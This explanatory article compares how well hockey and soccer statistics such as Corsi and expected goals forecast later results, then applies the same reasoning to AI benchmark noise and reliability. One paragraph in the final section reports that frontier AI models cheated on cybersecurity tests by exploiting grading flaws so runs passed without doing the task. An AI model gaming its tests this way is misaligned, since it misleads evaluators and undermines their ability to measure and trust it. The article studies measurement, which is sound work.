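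*'Staturday' Weekly Column #1* (Hobart, 2020) reproduces figures for the seasons since 2013 that probably come from this comparison. Bacon replied by testing his own model on about 150 team-seasons from 2014 to 2019, again using the first half of each season to predict the second. The table compares the R² values.

| Data and expected-goals model | Expected goals | Corsi |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Stat Trick | 0.24 | 0.23 |
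| Evolving-Hockey | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| MoneyPuck | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Bacon | 0.29 | 0.21 |

The top three rows are effectively tied. The gaps in R² between Corsi and expected goals are no larger than 0.01, which is how much Corsi's own R² varies between websites that should be counting the same attempts. Drag Like Pull may have favored Corsi because of his longer comparisons, which started in 2007 and 2009. Evolving-Hockey's row also shows that a good fit to single shots doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Its boosted trees separated goals from other shots better than older methods did, but the resulting team shares forecast no better than a plain count. In 2018 the site acknowledged that it had judged its model by AUC and log loss and had not run a forecasting test like Sprigings and Toumi's.

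Bacon's own result is much more favorable to expected goals, which had an R² of 0.29, compared with 0.21 for Corsi and 0.18 for past goals. Most of the gain over past goals came from the step from Corsi to expected goals, whereas in Sprigings and Toumi's test most of it seems to have come from counting shots. Some of Bacon's 0.08 gain over Corsi may come from leaving out blocked shots, which Corsi counts, rather than from weighting the shots. He didn't compare expected goals with Fenwick, which also leaves out blocked shots.

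Whether luck could explain the 0.08 difference depends on how closely Corsi and Bacon's expected goals correlate. If the correlation is 0.9, t is about 2.6, which is significant, but if it is 0.8, t is only about 1.8, which is not. In either case, a forecast using both would have an R² of about 0.29, so Corsi would add almost nothing to expected goals.

The two analysts studied largely the same seasons, so their disagreement must come mostly from their methods. Drag Like Pull corrected his data for the score and Bacon did not, which probably explains why Bacon's figure for Corsi is lower. Part of Bacon's case is that his uncorrected expected goals beat even the corrected Corsi. Their lead over Corsi shrinks from 0.08 to about 0.05 when Drag Like Pull's Corsi figures replace Bacon's.

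The rest of the gap could come from the model. Bacon's may be better than the other three, but he was also testing his own model and could choose the seasons and corrections. He trained it partly on games played after the ones it rated. This is unlikely to have helped much, because its inputs describe the shot and the state of the game, not the team or the shooter. Running all four models on the same team-seasons, with and without the score correction, would show which difference matters.

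### Forecasting without rebounds

Bacon's best predictor was a team's share of expected goals with rebounds excluded. He defined a rebound as a shot within two seconds of another by the same team. This predictor raised R² from 0.29 to 0.32. Goal shares in the two halves of the season correlated at about 0.42 (the square root of 0.18). If teams did not change at midseason, 0.42 is also the highest R² that any predictor could reach, and expected goals without rebounds would account for about three-quarters of the predictable variance.

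A forecast improves when it leaves out rebounds, even though they are some of the most dangerous shots in the game. A rebound depends on where the puck happens to bounce, and models give it a very high value. Suppose two teams each have 2.0 expected goals from their other shots, and one gets a rebound worth 0.5. That team's share of expected goals rises from 50 to 56 percent because of one bounce. If teams differ little in how many rebounds they can create, leaving rebounds out removes more luck than information.

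Bacon credits the idea to MoneyPuck's Peter Tanner, whose flurry adjustment also reduces the value of rebounds and improves forecasts. The extra 0.03 is not conclusive by itself, since t is only about 1.6 even if the two versions correlate at 0.97. Bacon recommends keeping rebounds in any account of past games, because the goals scored from them count.

### Did Corsi get worse?

Bacon believes that the ranking has changed over time as Corsi lost predictive power and expected goals gained it. He attributes Corsi's decline to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become less useful once people target it. He dates the decline to around the early 2010s, when teams' front offices began using Corsi to improve their rosters and players' agents began citing it in negotiations. He suspects that expected goals improved because the league began recording better data.

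Corsi could become a less useful measure if teams tried to raise it. For example, a team that takes and allows 45 shot attempts a game has a Corsi share of 50 percent. Taking five more long shots a game, each with a 2 percent chance of scoring, would raise its share to 52.6 percent but add only one expected goal every ten games.

However, the published figures do not establish a decline. The R² of about 0.3 from Sprigings and Toumi's period comes from random splits at the most favorable point in the season, while Bacon's 0.21 comes from a split by date without a score correction. With about 150 team-seasons, the 95 percent interval around 0.21 runs from roughly 0.10 to 0.33. To establish a decline, an analyst would have to apply one method to every season since 2007-08 and compare blocks of several seasons.

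If the decline is real, Corsi's popularity could have caused it in at least two ways, each with different effects on the data. Teams may have padded their totals with shots that were unlikely to score, which would weaken the link between attempts and goals. Corsi would still repeat well from one half of the season to the other, but it would correlate less with teams' underlying scoring rates, and more attempts would come from long range. The change should also be greatest among teams that adopted the statistic early. Alternatively, every team may have signed players with good Corsi figures until the differences between teams shrank. The spread of CF% would then narrow and its reliability would fall, even if an extra attempt was worth as much as before.

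Evidence from Bacon's own model counts against the better-data explanation but does not rule it out. If more accurate shot locations had made expected goals more informative, the model should have become better at separating goals from other shots. Its AUC at even strength was 0.778 in 2007-08 and 0.782 in 2020-21, and it stayed between 0.767 and 0.783 in all 14 seasons. But if a scorekeeper in one arena records every shot a few feet too far out, the league-wide AUC barely changes, while the home team's expected-goals total is distorted all season. Fewer such errors could therefore improve team forecasts without visibly improving the AUC.

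A direct test would use the same expected-goals formula for all seasons, so that only the data could change. The analyst could also add errors of the size and kind found in older records to recent shot locations, and measure how much less accurate the forecasts become. If accuracy hardly falls, better recording cannot explain the gain.

Expected goals are now the popular measure, so Goodhart's law also implies that they should be losing predictive power in turn, provided that teams can raise their totals without playing better. Expected goals may be harder to inflate this way than Corsi, because a harmless long shot adds little to them.

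### Recent seasons and richer data

Work on more recent seasons has mostly addressed other questions. Tests of Noel's skill-adjusted model and the yearly checks of nhlscraper, which extend to 2025-26, evaluate predictions for single shots. Hockey Analysis' *Quick Comparison of Four Public Expected Goal Models* compares league-wide totals over five seasons. At five-on-five, all four models' totals were higher relative to actual goals in the latest two seasons than in the three before. The models share their data and much of their design, so they also share errors, and their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

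Hockey Analysis' *Down the xG Rabbit Hole*, written near the end of the 2023-24 season, provides a more independent comparison. It compares two public models with one from the data company SportLogiq, which also has information on passes and odd-man rushes. All three models ranked Edmonton first in expected goal difference and put the same four teams at the bottom. SportLogiq and Evolving-Hockey, one of the public models, disagreed most about Colorado, which they put at 0.65 and 0.35 goals per game above even, respectively. Evolving-Hockey's league total was 6 percent higher than actual goals, but its team figures were closer to SportLogiq's than the other public model's were.

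So the extra information seems to change team ratings only modestly, as it did the average accuracy for single shots in Sznajder's data. The ratings could still differ in how well they forecast. If two measures correlate at 0.97 and one correlates with later goals at 0.50, the other's correlation with later goals could be anywhere from 0.27 to 0.70. The extremes are unlikely, but only a forecasting test can rule them out.

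Hockey Graphs' *Expected Goals Model with Pre-Shot Movement, Part 2* (2019) comes a little closer to such a test. It ranks teams with a model that includes Sznajder's passing data from about half of the games in 2016-17 and 2017-18. All four teams that reached the conference finals in 2019 were in the top six. This match with a later outcome is striking, but four teams in one postseason is a very small sample. The article also doesn't rank teams by Corsi or goals, which might have picked out the same teams.

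The five seasons from 2021-22 to 2025-26, with 32 teams each, add 160 new team-seasons. That might be enough to confirm an advantage over Corsi as large as Bacon's, but an advantage half that size would probably go undetected.

### The tests side by side

The table lists the team-level tests. Results are R² unless marked otherwise.

| Study | Seasons | Predictor | Target | Result | Main weakness |
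|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Macdonald's Sloan model (2012) | 2007-08 to 2010-11 | Regression on goals, shots, hits and faceoffs | Goals per 60 minutes in even-numbered games | Correlation of 0.55; Corsi 0.37 | Does not weight single shots |
| Macdonald and colleagues (2012) | 2008-09 to 2010-11 | Weighted shots | Goals per 60 minutes in even-numbered away games | No visible gain over shot counts | Too few teams to detect a small gain |
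| Sprigings and Toumi (2015) | 2007-08 to 2014-15, without 2012-13 | Expected goals with shooter multiplier | Share of goals in the remaining games | Ahead of Corsi and goals after about 20 games | Gain over Corsi may come from shooting talent alone |
| Drag Like Pull (2018) | 2013-14 to 2016-17 | Scoring chances | Share of goals in last 41 games | 0.274; Corsi 0.231 | Difference could be luck; did not test expected goals directly |
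| Drag Like Pull, later comparison | Since 2013 | Three public expected-goals models | Later goals | 0.22 to 0.24; Corsi 0.23 to 0.24 | Differences far too small to rank the measures |
| Bacon (2020) | 2014 to 2019 | Expected goals, with and without rebounds | Share of goals in second half | 0.29 with rebounds, 0.32 without; Corsi 0.21; goals 0.18 | Tested his own model, without a score correction |

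## Does soccer give the same answer?

In soccer, as in hockey, expected goals predict later results better than past goals do. Unlike in hockey, a team's share of shots has predicted results no better than its share of goals in recent European seasons, so the gain from expected goals seems to come from weighting each shot by its chance of scoring rather than from counting shots.

Soccer is a useful second test because its conditions are different. Goals are even scarcer than in hockey. England's Premier League had 1,071 goals in 2021-22, according to The Conversation, a site where academics write for the public. That is about 54 per team over a 38-match season, whereas an NHL team scoring at the 2025-26 average would have about 258 goals in 82 games. Soccer teams score on roughly one shot in ten, while NHL teams take about 19 shot attempts per goal, so counting shots enlarges the sample less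 in soccer.

The gaps between teams are larger in soccer than in hockey. *Expected goals in football* (Mead, O'Hare and McMenemy, 2023) used Elo ratings, which rise when a team wins and rise more when it beats a strong opponent, and found that a small elite stood apart from the other teams in Europe's five biggest leagues. Over five seasons, the only champion from outside that elite was Leicester City in 2015-16. Larger gaps make goals reliable after fewer games. Heuer and Rubner's figures imply a reliability of 0.55 for goal difference after 17 Bundesliga matches, compared with about 0.42 for goal share after 41 games in Bacon's hockey data.

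Soccer also allows a cleaner comparison between expected goals and shot counts. Soccer data, unlike the NHL's, include the shooter's location on blocked shots, so soccer models can assign those shots a value too. The two measures then cover nearly the same events, so any difference in their forecasts comes mostly from the weight expected goals gives each shot.

### Forecasting the rest of the season

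In January 2015 the analyst Sander Ijtsma published a blog post called "The best predictor for future performance is Expected Goals". He used data from two seasons of the top leagues in England, Spain, Germany, Italy and France, and one season of the Dutch league. After each match day he calculated the R² between teams' shares of expected goals so far and their points per game in the remaining matches. He did the same for points per game so far and for shares of goals, shots and shots on target.

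Expected goals (xG) reached the highest R² by a clear margin. After five matches, xG predicted as well as the share of goals did at any point in the season. The post is probably the source of the common claim that xG becomes predictive after about four matches.

In *The Replication Project* (2022), McKinley repeated the test on newer data from the same five leagues, starting with the 2017-18 season and omitting the season the pandemic disrupted. His total of 14,608 games appears to count each match once for each team, so the actual number would be about 7,300. He shuffled the order of the matches 1,000 times and averaged the results to get smoother curves.

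Expected goals again predicted future points best at every stage of the season, but by a smaller margin. McKinley found it superior to points per game after 8 matches, compared with 4 in the older data. Since it led at every stage, he presumably means the point at which it passed the best figure that points per game ever reached. The curve for expected goals had barely changed, and its lead shrank because the other measures predicted better than before. McKinley notes that *A Goal Scoring Probability Model for Shots* (Anzer and Bauer, 2021), which used 105,627 Bundesliga shots to build its model, also found a smaller lead.

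Wider gaps between teams could explain the change, because they make goals and points more reliable. University College Dublin (2021) reported that European results became more predictable between 1993 and 2019, based on almost 88,000 matches. Luck may also explain some of the larger lead Ijtsma found, because he had only about 214 team-seasons.

*Expected goals, gamestate, and predictiveness* (ElHabr, 2024) extended the data to 2024, again without the 2020 season. The table gives the first match day on which each measure's R² passed 0.5 in the five European leagues.

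| Measure of the season so far | Predicting later share of goals | Predicting later points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of expected goals | 9 | 13 |
| Share of goals | 11 | 15 |
| Share of shots on target | 12 | 16 |
| Points per game | 13 | 16 |
| Share of all shots | Never | Never |

Expected goals reached the threshold of 0.5 two matches sooner than goals did. The threshold is arbitrary, but it helps in interpreting the four-match claim. ElHabr points out that Ijtsma was describing where his curve leveled off, and that its R² did not pass 0.5 until between match days 10 and 15.

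ElHabr's code mistakenly counts the match on the dividing day in both the past and the future, so on match day 9 it uses matches 1 to 9 to predict matches 9 to 38. Based on Heuer and Rubner's Bundesliga variances, this overlap would raise the R² of goal difference on match day 11 by about 0.03. The overlap helps goals the most, because the same lucky goals count in both the past and the future, so expected goals' true lead is probably a little larger than the table shows.

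The code also adds up later points without dividing by the number of matches left. German teams play 34 matches rather than 38, so they look worse than they were. This adds error to every forecast of points and may partly explain why those forecasts reach 0.5 later.

### Why plain shots do worse than in hockey

After one match, the share of shots predicted the share of goals best, with an R² of 0.187, compared with 0.182 for expected goals and 0.165 for goals. By match day 11, the R² for goals had passed 0.5, a level that shots never reached. A measure with little noise but limited relevance should predict relatively well early and then fall behind, as shots did here.

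Goals overtake shots as a predictor sooner than in hockey for at least two reasons. Shots are only about ten times as common as goals, and the large gaps between teams show up in goals quickly. A plain shot count also misses more of what makes a soccer team good. Mead and colleagues found that shots by highly rated teams were more likely to go in, which could reflect better chances, better finishing or both. The scoring chances that Heuer and Rubner used did not have this problem, but the journalists who counted them left out the hopeless shots.

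ElHabr tried three other measures. The first was a team's share of passes into the penalty area. The second was expected goals on target, which leaves out shots that miss and accounts for where in the goal the others were heading. It is closer to actual goals than ordinary xG is, but it predicted future results less well. The third added expected goals to "expected assisted goals", the value of shots that followed a teammate's pass. This sum passed 0.5 after 7 matches for goals and 10 for points, the earliest of any measure.

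The combination counts a shot twice if a pass set it up. ElHabr found the combination odd for a team statistic, but the double counting may be why it works. Penalties and most rebounds do not follow a pass, so they count for relatively less. Bacon's hockey forecasts also improved when he left out rebounds.

### Weaker forecasts in the United States

McKinley and ElHabr each ran a separate test on Major League Soccer (MLS), the top league in the United States and Canada. Every measure was a much weaker predictor there. In McKinley's data, expected goals did not clearly predict better than the other measures when he kept the matches in their real order, but it did predict best when he shuffled them. He adds that Howard Hamilton found no advantage for expected goals in Argentina's 2015 and 2016 seasons. Both leagues had unbalanced schedules, in which teams do not all face the same opponents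 equally often.

ElHabr cites the analyst Mike Imburgio, who attributed the weaker forecasts to the similar strength of MLS teams, which a salary cap helps to maintain. When lasting differences between teams are smaller, the highest R² that any predictor can reach is lower. The NHL also has a salary cap, so the higher R² values in European soccer, above 0.5 compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in hockey, do not show that soccer's models are better.

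### Leaving out lopsided scores

Teams that are well ahead often stop attacking, which could make their expected goals misleading. Ijtsma considered leaving out those minutes, but thought the effect was so small that the correction would do more harm than good. ElHabr tested the correction with two definitions of a close match.

Using only expected goals from minutes when the score was tied discards more than half the data, and it made forecasts of later points worse in both Europe and MLS. Using all minutes when the teams were no more than one goal apart keeps 83 percent of playing time, and the forecasts were almost as good as with the full match.

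Expected goals from the remaining minutes had an R² close to 0 when ElHabr used them alone, partly because there are so few such minutes. Early in a season, some teams have hardly played with a two-goal gap. The result shows that analysts lose little by ignoring those minutes, though play in them may still be meaningful.

ElHabr did not try adjusting for the score instead of discarding data. That adjustment worked better in Hockey Graphs' tests, so it might still help in soccer.

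### A model that knows the team

Mead and colleagues also concluded that expected goals predict a team's future success better than traditional statistics do. They built their models on data from the 2017-18 season in the five big leagues. Their best model used boosted trees and had an AUC of 0.80. Its expected goals gave better forecasts than those of StatsBomb, a leading data company.

However, their model accounts for the club and the shooter as well as the shot, so it does not estimate what an average team would score from the same shots. Its 20 inputs include the club's Elo rating, its average spending per new player, its finishing position in the previous season and the shooter's market value. In the Premier League model, market value, club spending and Elo were the third, fourth and fifth most important inputs. A rich club's shots can therefore get higher values than a poor club's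 from the same spot. Heuer and Rubner had already found that market values improve forecasts, so a fair comparison would combine the traditional statistics with market values too.

Information from later in the season may also have leaked into the model's forecasts. A club's average spending is one number for the whole season, so it can identify the club almost as well as its name. Mead and colleagues trained the model on a random 70 percent of the season's shots. The model could learn from matches in April that a certain club converts well, and then raise the value of that club's shots in October. Its forecasts would then look better than they could have been at the time. The study is good evidence that this mixture of shot quality and team strength predicts well, but weak evidence about shot quality alone.

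### The case for goals

Laurence Shaw defended goals as a predictor in The Conversation in 2022. His main example was a 1997 model by Mark Dixon and Stuart Coles, which uses past scores to give each team an attack rating and a defense rating, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. To forecast a match, the model combines each team's attack rating with the other's defense rating and adds a boost for the home side.

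Shaw argued that goals are the best data because only goals affect results. A shot count treats a penalty the same as a hopeful long-range shot. He accepted that goals are scarce. The Dixon-Coles model could use only the three goals from Liverpool's 2-1 win over Tottenham in November 2022, while an xG model could use all 27 shots. Dixon and Coles compensated by using three years of results, although most teams change many of their players and staff in that time.

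Shaw concluded that nobody had shown that an xG model predicts future results better than Dixon-Coles, and cited a 2022 study that found Dixon-Coles was still the gold standard. That study is probably *Forty years of score-based soccer match outcome prediction*, which Hubáček (2024) lists among the publications behind his thesis. Its title suggests that it compares only models that use scores. If so, it found that Dixon-Coles beat other ways of using goals, but didn't test it against expected goals.

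The tests by Ijtsma, McKinley and ElHabr compared expected goals with goals, and expected goals predicted better. But the tests used goals from a single season, without adjusting for opponents. Three years of adjusted goals would be a stronger comparison, because extra matches improve predictions from goals more than predictions from a proxy. The direct test would be to forecast the same matches twice with the Dixon-Coles model, once using goals and once using expected goals.

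### Chances that never became shots

Ordinary expected goals give no credit for an attack that ends without a shot. *Beyond Expected Goals* (Pipping-Gamón, Feng and Sabin, 2026) gives an example from a Champions League match between Real Madrid and Manchester City in February 2025. Rodrygo's shot from 35 yards added about 0.03 to Real's expected goals. Moments later, a much more dangerous cross just missed a teammate in front of the goal and added nothing.

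Their measure, xG+, uses cameras that track the ball and every player. It has three steps:

1. One boosted-tree model estimates the chance that the team will shoot within the next second.
2. Another estimates the chance that a shot from that position would score.
3. Multiplying the two gives xG+ for that moment.

Here is an invented attack.

| Moment | Chance of a shot | Chance of scoring if they shoot | xG+ |
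|---|---|---|---|
| Ball on the wing | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Cross reaches the goalmouth | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.120 |
| Defender clears | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 |

One way to value the whole attack is to calculate the chance of at least one goal, 1 − (0.995 × 0.88 × 0.995), or about 0.13. Another is to use only the chance of a goal at its most dangerous moment, 0.12. If nobody shoots, ordinary expected goals give the attack 0.

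Both methods keep an attack's value from exceeding one goal, as MoneyPuck's flurry adjustment does in hockey. In a 2025 match between Orlando and Philadelphia, four quick shots added up to 1.63 expected goals, but the same four values give a 0.91 chance of at least one goal.

Pipping-Gamón and colleagues tested xG+ on the 114 match days of three Premier League seasons, 2022-23 to 2024-25. They left out one match day at a time, estimated each team's attack and defense from the other 113, and predicted the goals on the missing day. This is easier than a real forecast because the 113 include later matches. In a robustness check, they held back a fixed fifth of the match days and trained the models on ten different samples of the rest. The last column gives the range of improvement in that check over the usual method, summed expected goals.

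| Measure | How they combined it | Squared error in main test | Reduction in error in robustness check |
|---|---|---|---|
| xG+ | At least one goal | 2.84 | 0.061 to 0.112 |
| xG+ | Best moment | 2.84 | 0.046 to 0.093 |
| Chance of a shot | At least one shot | 2.90 | 0.072 to 0.122 |
| Chance of a shot | Best moment | 2.87 | 0.057 to 0.108 |
| Expected goals | At least one goal | 2.94 | 0.096 to 0.146 |
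| Expected goals | Best moment | 2.91 | 0.050 to 0.106 |
| Expected goals | Sum of all shots | 2.90 | – |

In the main test, xG+ had the lowest error, about 2 percent below summed expected goals. The ranges of error across match days overlapped heavily, mostly because some match days are harder to predict than others, so a day-by-day comparison is more informative. The two versions of xG+ beat summed expected goals on 69 and 70 of the 114 days, which would happen only about 1 percent of the time if the methods were equally good and the days independent.

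The measures rank differently in the robustness check. Expected goals combined by attack did worst in the main test but improved the most in the check, and xG+ improved the least. All six alternatives beat the simple sum in the check, which is stronger evidence against adding up shots from the same attack as if all of them could score than it is for near-misses improving forecasts.

The errors are also strangely large. Premier League teams scored about 1.5 goals a match in these seasons. If goals came at random at that rate, guessing 1.5 every time would give a squared error of about 1.5. The reported errors may be larger because the test compared actual goals with the logarithm of predicted goals, which the statistical software R returns by default for this kind of model. Since the logarithm of 1.5 is about 0.4, that would give an error of about 1.5 + (1.5 − 0.4)², or 2.7. If so, the small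 differences in the main test may not reflect accuracy at all.

Past goals were not among the measures tested, so the study does not answer Shaw either.

### Does finishing skill last?

After the match against Tottenham, Liverpool's manager, Jürgen Klopp, credited the quality of Mohamed Salah, who had scored twice from three shots worth 0.67 expected goals. If players like Salah can consistently score more than their expected goals, past goals contain lasting information that expected goals miss.

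Pipping-Gamón and colleagues measured how well three kinds of surplus carried over from one season to the next for individual players.

| Surplus | Correlation between seasons |
|---|---|
| Goals minus expected goals | 0.12 |
| Goals minus xG+ | 0.35 |
| Shots minus expected shots | 0.63 |

Scoring more than expected barely persisted, but taking more shots than expected did persist. In 2023-24, for example, Erling Haaland took 112 shots when the model predicted 67.5. Some of this persistence reflects players' roles, since the ten largest surpluses all belong to attacking players and the ten largest deficits to midfielders and defenders, who are more likely to pass. Comparing forwards only with other forwards would show how much of the 0.63 is skill.

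The low figure for finishing does not mean that finishing skill is unimportant. Davis and Robberechts (2024), in *Biases in Expected Goals Models Confound Finishing Ability*, simulated players of known skill. A player who finished 10 percent better than average and took 100 shots in a season scored 0.93 goals more than expected on average, but luck typically moved the total by 2.87 goals either way. If players' finishing varied by about 10 percent, the reliability of one season's surplus would be

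0.93² ÷ (0.93² + 2.87²) = 0.10

Real but modest differences in skill would therefore produce a correlation of about 0.1. Even a player who finished 25 percent better than average, roughly Lionel Messi's level, and took 100 shots a season would have only a 70 percent chance of beating his expected goals in at least four of five seasons. In the five big leagues, only 9 percent of players who take any shots in a season take more than 50.

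Davis and Robberechts give two further reasons why goals minus expected goals is a poor measure of finishing. The first is that it mixes different kinds of shots. Over five seasons, Paul Pogba scored 17 goals from shots worth 20.85 expected goals, which makes him look like a poor finisher, but he scored more than expected from long range. Riyad Mahrez scored 14.6 more goals than expected, but only 9.0 more when the 17 shots that deflected off another player are excluded.

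The second is that good finishers take more shots, so they are overrepresented in the data that train the model. This makes the model's "average" player better than a real average player, which shrinks the surplus of the best finishers. Davis and Robberechts corrected for this by adjusting the model until its probabilities matched the results within each of nine groups, defined by position and how often players shoot. They then weighted the groups by number of players instead of number of shots. Messi's surplus over 1,862 open-play shots rose about 17 percent, from 128 goals to 150. In a separate check on one Premier League season, the ranking of players hardly changed.

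This bias matters more for judging players than for forecasting teams. A model that gives slightly higher values to the kinds of shots good finishers take may even predict goals a little better, because those players will probably take such shots again.

### Measures that go beyond shots

Expected goals leave out passing, pressing and control of the ball. In *A Critical Analysis of the Expected Goals (xG) Metric in Professional Soccer*, Romano (2025) used 2,960 matches to compare them with a model based on dozens of counts of such events. Expected goals gave the correct result (home win, draw or away win) in 62.3 percent of matches, the event counts in 65.7 percent, and the two together in 67.6 percent.

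Each model identifies a match's result using events from that same match, so these are not forecasts. The event counts include shots on target, which were among the most influential inputs, and almost every goal is also a shot on target. The score may also affect other counts, since a team that is ahead defends more and makes more clearances. Romano also found that the team with more expected goals won only 61 percent of the time, and took this as a sign of the measure's limits. But nearly a quarter of the matches were draws, so if those count as failures, even a measure that identified every winner would have been right only about 76 percent of the time.

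ElHabr mentions a more relevant result from MLS, where broader measures, including completed passes into the area in front of the penalty box, predicted a team's future points better than expected goals did. This supports Romano's view that shots capture only part of what makes a team good, at least in a league where expected goals predict poorly.

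## How does an AI test suite differ from a hockey season?

An AI test suite, or benchmark, is a fixed set of tasks, called items, with a rule for which answers pass. SWE-bench Verified, for example, contains 500 real software problems. An AI agent tries to fix each one, and automated checks show whether it succeeded. The parts of such a test seem to match those of a hockey season.

| Hockey | AI test |
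|---|---|
| Team | Model, or a model plus the software that lets it use tools |
| Shot attempt | One run at one task |
| Goal | Pass |
| Share of goals | Pass rate |
| Expected goals | Sum of graded scores or estimated chances of success |
| Later games | New tasks, new runs or real use |

The match is imperfect, and the differences affect how much a proxy can improve on a count of passes.

### Teams create their shots, but evaluators assign the tasks

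A good hockey team usually takes more shots than its opponents, so a count of shot attempts is a good predictor in hockey. In an AI test, the evaluator chooses the number of runs and normally gives every model the same number. A count of runs therefore can't show which model is better.

Weighting the runs by task difficulty doesn't distinguish the models either. Suppose earlier models passed three tasks 80, 30 and 5 percent of the time. Every model that attempts all three then has 0.80 + 0.30 + 0.05 = 1.15 expected passes. Expected goals, by contrast, differ between teams because some teams get into better positions to shoot.

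The counterpart of a shot's position is the state a model has reached by its own work. Two agents might each spend an hour on the same programming task and fail. Halfway through, agent A had found the faulty function, while agent B was still editing the wrong file. If 40 percent of earlier runs that reached A's state went on to pass, but only 2 percent of those that reached B's did, these estimates distinguish the agents even though both failed.

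The probability a model assigns to the right answer also differs between models on the same item. It measures something about the model's answer, whereas an average pass rate measures only how hard the task is.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, also uses difficulty but for a different purpose. It estimates the ability of each test taker and the difficulty of each item from the record of passes and failures. In its simplest version, the Rasch model,

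chance of passing = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty)))

In item response theory, a model with an ability of 1 has a 73 percent chance of passing an item with a difficulty of 0 and a 27 percent chance of passing one with a difficulty of 2. These chances come from the same logistic function that many expected-goals models use, but item response theory estimates ability from pass-or-fail results, so it can't show how close a failed run came to passing.

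If every model attempts every item once, the Rasch estimate ranks the models exactly as the pass rate does, because it depends only on the number of passes. The method is more useful when models have attempted different items, because it can correct for an easier or harder selection. More elaborate versions give extra weight to items that separate strong models from weak ones.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, fitted an extended Rasch model to nine agent benchmarks, with results missing for many combinations of models and tests. They then compared its ability estimates with results on four other benchmarks. On average, the estimates ordered about 89 percent of model pairs the same way the other benchmarks did, compared with 73 percent for a simple average of scores. This is evidence of predictive validity, but each comparison covered only 6 to 20 models.

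The method also has trouble when a model passes an item on one run and fails it on the next. Wang (2025) argues in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that this noise makes it impossible to get a reliable signal from a few questions, and cites two earlier studies in which item response theory worked poorly for language models.

### A pass is itself a proxy

Goals decide hockey games, but passing a benchmark matters only as evidence of whether a model is useful or safe in real use, which is what developers and users care about. In the earlier rule for comparing predictors, usefulness or safety in real use is the target T, and its correlation with the lasting pass rate (ρ_YT) is below 1. Adding test items, like adding hockey games, does not raise this correlation.

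A graded score might therefore predict real use better than the pass rate, even when luck barely affects the pass rate. Suppose the pass rate has a reliability of 0.95 and its lasting level correlates at 0.70 with usefulness, so its ρ² × r is 0.47. A graded score with a reliability of 0.90 and a correlation of 0.75 would reach 0.51. An evaluator would need data on real use to show this advantage, because later passes on the same benchmark are only another proxy.

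Passes can be misleading, partly because models cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK's AI Security Institute tested five of the most capable models on cybersecurity tasks, and all five cheated. A run that exploits a flaw in the grading can pass without doing the task. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that in one Terminal-Bench 4.0 task, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 did an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the test measured. A grading flaw may let the same trick pass on every run, so, like scorekeeper bias in hockey, it can lower a measure's relevance without lowering its reliability.

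### Luck in large and small tests

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in a test as a random sample from a much larger set of possible questions. If a model passes a fraction p of N independent items, the standard deviation of its score due to chance is

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

The next table compares this formula's results for two invented tests with the earlier example of goals over half a hockey season. The spread is the standard deviation of lasting differences between models or teams.

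| | 500 items | 20 hard tasks | Goals in 41 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average pass rate | 50% | 3% | – |
| Lasting spread | 10 points | 3 points | 8% |
| Chance spread | 2.2 points | 3.8 points | 10.7% |
| **Reliability** | **0.95** | **0.38** | **0.36** |
| ρ that a noise-free proxy needs to win | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The bottom row is the square root of reliability. With 500 items, past passes predict later passes so well that even a noise-free proxy would need an almost perfect correlation with the lasting pass rate to predict them better. On the 20 hard tasks, a proxy has much more room to improve on past passes, and one with a reliability of 0.80 would need a ρ of about 0.69.

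The small test contains little information because passes are rare. A model with a 3 percent chance of passing each task fails all 20 tasks 54 percent of the time. Half of a group of models could easily tie at zero even if some were several times better than others.

The formula also gives misleading error bars in such cases. If a model passes none of 20 tasks, the formula gives an error of exactly zero, although a model with a 14 percent chance of passing each task would fail all 20 about one time in 20. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the usual error bars suit benchmarks with thousands of items but are inadequate for small ones.

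### Running the same test again

A hockey league can't replay a game with the same players in the same condition and no memory of the first attempt. An evaluator can reset a task and run the same model again. This makes it possible to separate two sources of luck that a hockey analyst can't pull apart:

total variance = variance from the choice of items + variance between runs of the same item

Running each item K times divides the second part by K and leaves the first part unchanged. In Miller's example, the chance of passing is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across items. Two runs per item reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds.

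Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much scores on SWE-bench Verified vary between runs in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They tested three models with two scaffolds, the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its actions. Each combination attempted all 500 tasks ten times, at two settings of the model's randomness. The best and worst of ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, so a reported improvement of two or three points based on single runs could easily be luck.

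One of their agents, DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold, passed 34.4 percent of tasks on average. Averaged across tasks, the chance that it would pass a task at least once in five attempts was 52.9 percent, and the chance that it would pass all five times was 15.5 percent. Its scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Miller's formula gives a total standard deviation of 2.1 points, so about half of the variance came from rerunning the same tasks and the rest from the choice of tasks.

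The luck of item selection affects a comparison less when both models attempt the same items, because an unusually hard set lowers both scores. Miller recommends calculating the difference between the models' scores on each item and basing the error bar on those differences. If the models' pass chances correlate at 0.5 across items and results don't vary between runs, this paired comparison halves the variance compared with treating the scores as independent.

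Miller says the reduction is one third, but his own figures (variances of 1/12 for each model and a covariance of 1/24) give one half.

Based on the same figures, an evaluator would need about 730 items to detect a three-point difference 80 percent of the time, or 969 with Miller's smaller reduction. If answers also vary between runs as in his earlier example, a 198-item test can detect a difference of about 13 points with one run per item and about 7 points with ten.

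Wang found that combining pairing with repeated runs lets an evaluator detect much smaller differences between models. Without either method, two models that each pass about half of the 164 programming problems in HumanEval must differ by 11 points for the result to be significant. Either method alone lowers the threshold to 8 points, and both together lower it to between 2 and 4. Models with similar overall scores tend to pass and fail the same problems, so most of the noise that remains after pairing comes from variation between runs.

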